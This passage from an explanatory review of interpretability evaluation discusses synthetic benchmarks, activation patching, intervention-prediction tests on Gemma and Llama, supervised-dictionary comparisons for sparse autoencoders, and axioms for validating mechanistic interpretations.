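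SynthSAEBench has a comparable complication. Its recommended SAEs have too few latents for all the planted features, which encourages each latent to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard recovery under these conditions as the problem to solve. But nobody knows how large the shortage is in a language model, or whether it does the same harm there. The students in the Lottery study may also be harder to read than a model that acquired a similar quirk in ordinary training. The oracle identified the quirk in 6.0% of cases for students of models that received DPO after their normal training, and in 10.8% for models with the quirk built into their normal DPO stage.

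*MIB* reports that exact activation patching failed on a planted mechanism but did well on an ordinary model performing the same task. This method swaps the value passing through one connection at a time and measures the effect on the output. On a network trained to complete "John gave a drink to" by a known mechanism, patching scored 0.28 at ranking true connections above false ones, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. On GPT-2 Small, the circuits it found reproduced the model's behaviour more closely than those of any other method. Their average distance from the full model, across many circuit sizes, was 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

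The comparison is imperfect because the planted test checked whether connections were right, while the score for GPT-2 measures only behaviour, and circuits with the wrong connections might still behave well. Patching is also so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it did poorly on another ordinary model, Qwen-2.5. Still, it found the best-scoring circuits for GPT-2, which anyone who rejected it after the planted test would have missed.

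On average, failures on a test probably carry over to networks with unknown rules better than successes do, but each failure needs its own argument. That argument is stronger if another method succeeds on the same test. Classifiers trained with labels identified the features in SynthSAEBench almost perfectly, and gradient attribution found relevant fields in Pando, so the SAEs failed to recover information that was available. This could still be due to either a general weakness of SAEs or something peculiar to the test.

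### Testing predictions about interventions

Researchers can also test a tool's explanation on the unfamiliar network, which avoids the question of whether that network resembles the ones with known rules. For example, they can use the explanation to predict what an intervention will do before carrying it out, preferably on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation.

*MIB* does this with several language models whose mechanisms nobody planted. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model adds the ones, carries a 1 to the tens if necessary, and then adds the tens. It should carry a 1 in 17 + 25 and nothing in 30 + 47. If a set of features represents the carried digit, copying their values from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

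Another hypothesis is that the model answers multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the correct answer and then looking up the letter at that position. To separate the two steps, the researchers used pairs of questions with different answer positions and different letters. If they copy only the position from the second question into the first, the model should give the letter at that position in the first question. If they copy the letter, it should give the letter from the second question.

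The table shows how often the output matched the prediction, in per cent, averaged over layers. Gemma here is Gemma-2-2B, and Llama is Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the researchers copied | Answer letter, Gemma | Answer position, Gemma | Carried digit, Gemma | Carried digit, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 95 | 79 | 31 | 52 |
| Selected single coordinates of the activation | 89 | 56 | 33 | 52 |
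| Selected SAE latents | 76 | 48 | 32 | 41 |
| The whole activation | 62 | 43 | 30 | 35 |

The results support the account of how the models answer multiple-choice questions. For addition, Gemma's results were at chance, and Llama's showed only faint signs of a carried digit. The models may add in some other way, or they may carry a digit and the methods were applied in the wrong place. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

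SAE latents did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates, even though the researchers used the hypothesis to select the most suitable latents, which an unsupervised method normally couldn't do. This is more direct evidence about SAEs on language models than any planted test could provide, but it covers only a few variables and SAEs that other researchers had trained.

A successful prediction can show that certain features play the role of a certain variable for the inputs and interventions tested, but other explanations may pass the same test. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons passed every intervention. Such a test also covers only variables that someone has already thought of.

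### Comparing with a supervised dictionary

A low score on a language model is hard to interpret if nobody knows how well any method could do. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a labeled dictionary to use as a standard for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research suggested that three things matter: the name to be predicted (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

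The researchers computed a direction for each value, such as "the name to be predicted is Mary", by taking the average activation over all sentences with that value and subtracting the average over all sentences. To change Mary to Alex inside the model, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Alex. They counted an edit as correct if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted the activation from a sentence that contained Alex.

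SAE latents need not correspond one to one with these directions, and Makelov and colleagues didn't require them to. They let each edit remove one latent and add another, and chose the pair that brought the activation closest to the desired one. But an SAE that had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, as a clustering would, could make every edit perfectly by replacing the whole description at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

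Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. All of these SAEs were trained on sentences from the task, and standard SAEs trained on general text did worse. Makelov and colleagues also tried an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, and its edits were much less successful. In the Gemma experiments, an SAE whose decoder was kept near its random start edited as well as a trained one, so Makelov and colleagues' test appears to be a more demanding test of what an SAE has learned.

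Such a comparison can show that an SAE separates and controls particular properties about as well as a method that was given them in advance. It gives little evidence about properties nobody listed, and finding those is the main reason to use an unsupervised method. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of properties influences the results, that the sentences all follow a template, and that finding suitable properties for each new task takes work.

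### Stating what an interpretation has to satisfy

Both kinds of check leave the researcher to decide how much evidence is enough. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms, or formal conditions, for making that decision. It treats an interpretation as a program that works on features, and requires the program to capture the meaning of the network's computation. Researchers must also present evidence that their interpretation satisfies the axioms.

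An interpretation can match a network's answers and still be wrong about how the network computes them. For example, the two small networks both answer "yes if A and B, or if C". An interpretation that first computes "A and B" matches the answers of both, but a standard that also checks the intermediate steps should reject it for the network with one middle neuron.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* applies its axioms to the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, and to a previously unexplained transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The task in a 2-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "x or y" and "not x or z". The transformer's attention patterns were not enough to explain its second and final block, so the researchers trained decision trees to describe what that block computes. They presented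 evidence that the whole interpretation satisfied the axioms.

This evidence concerns the mechanism of a network whose internal steps nobody planted. It can show that a particular program describes the network well, by a standard that other people can inspect and repeat. But the network is small and learned a single, precisely defined task, and the axioms apply only once someone has an interpretation to test. No such definition covers everything a language model does, so a program that passed for one task would still leave the rest of the model unexplained.
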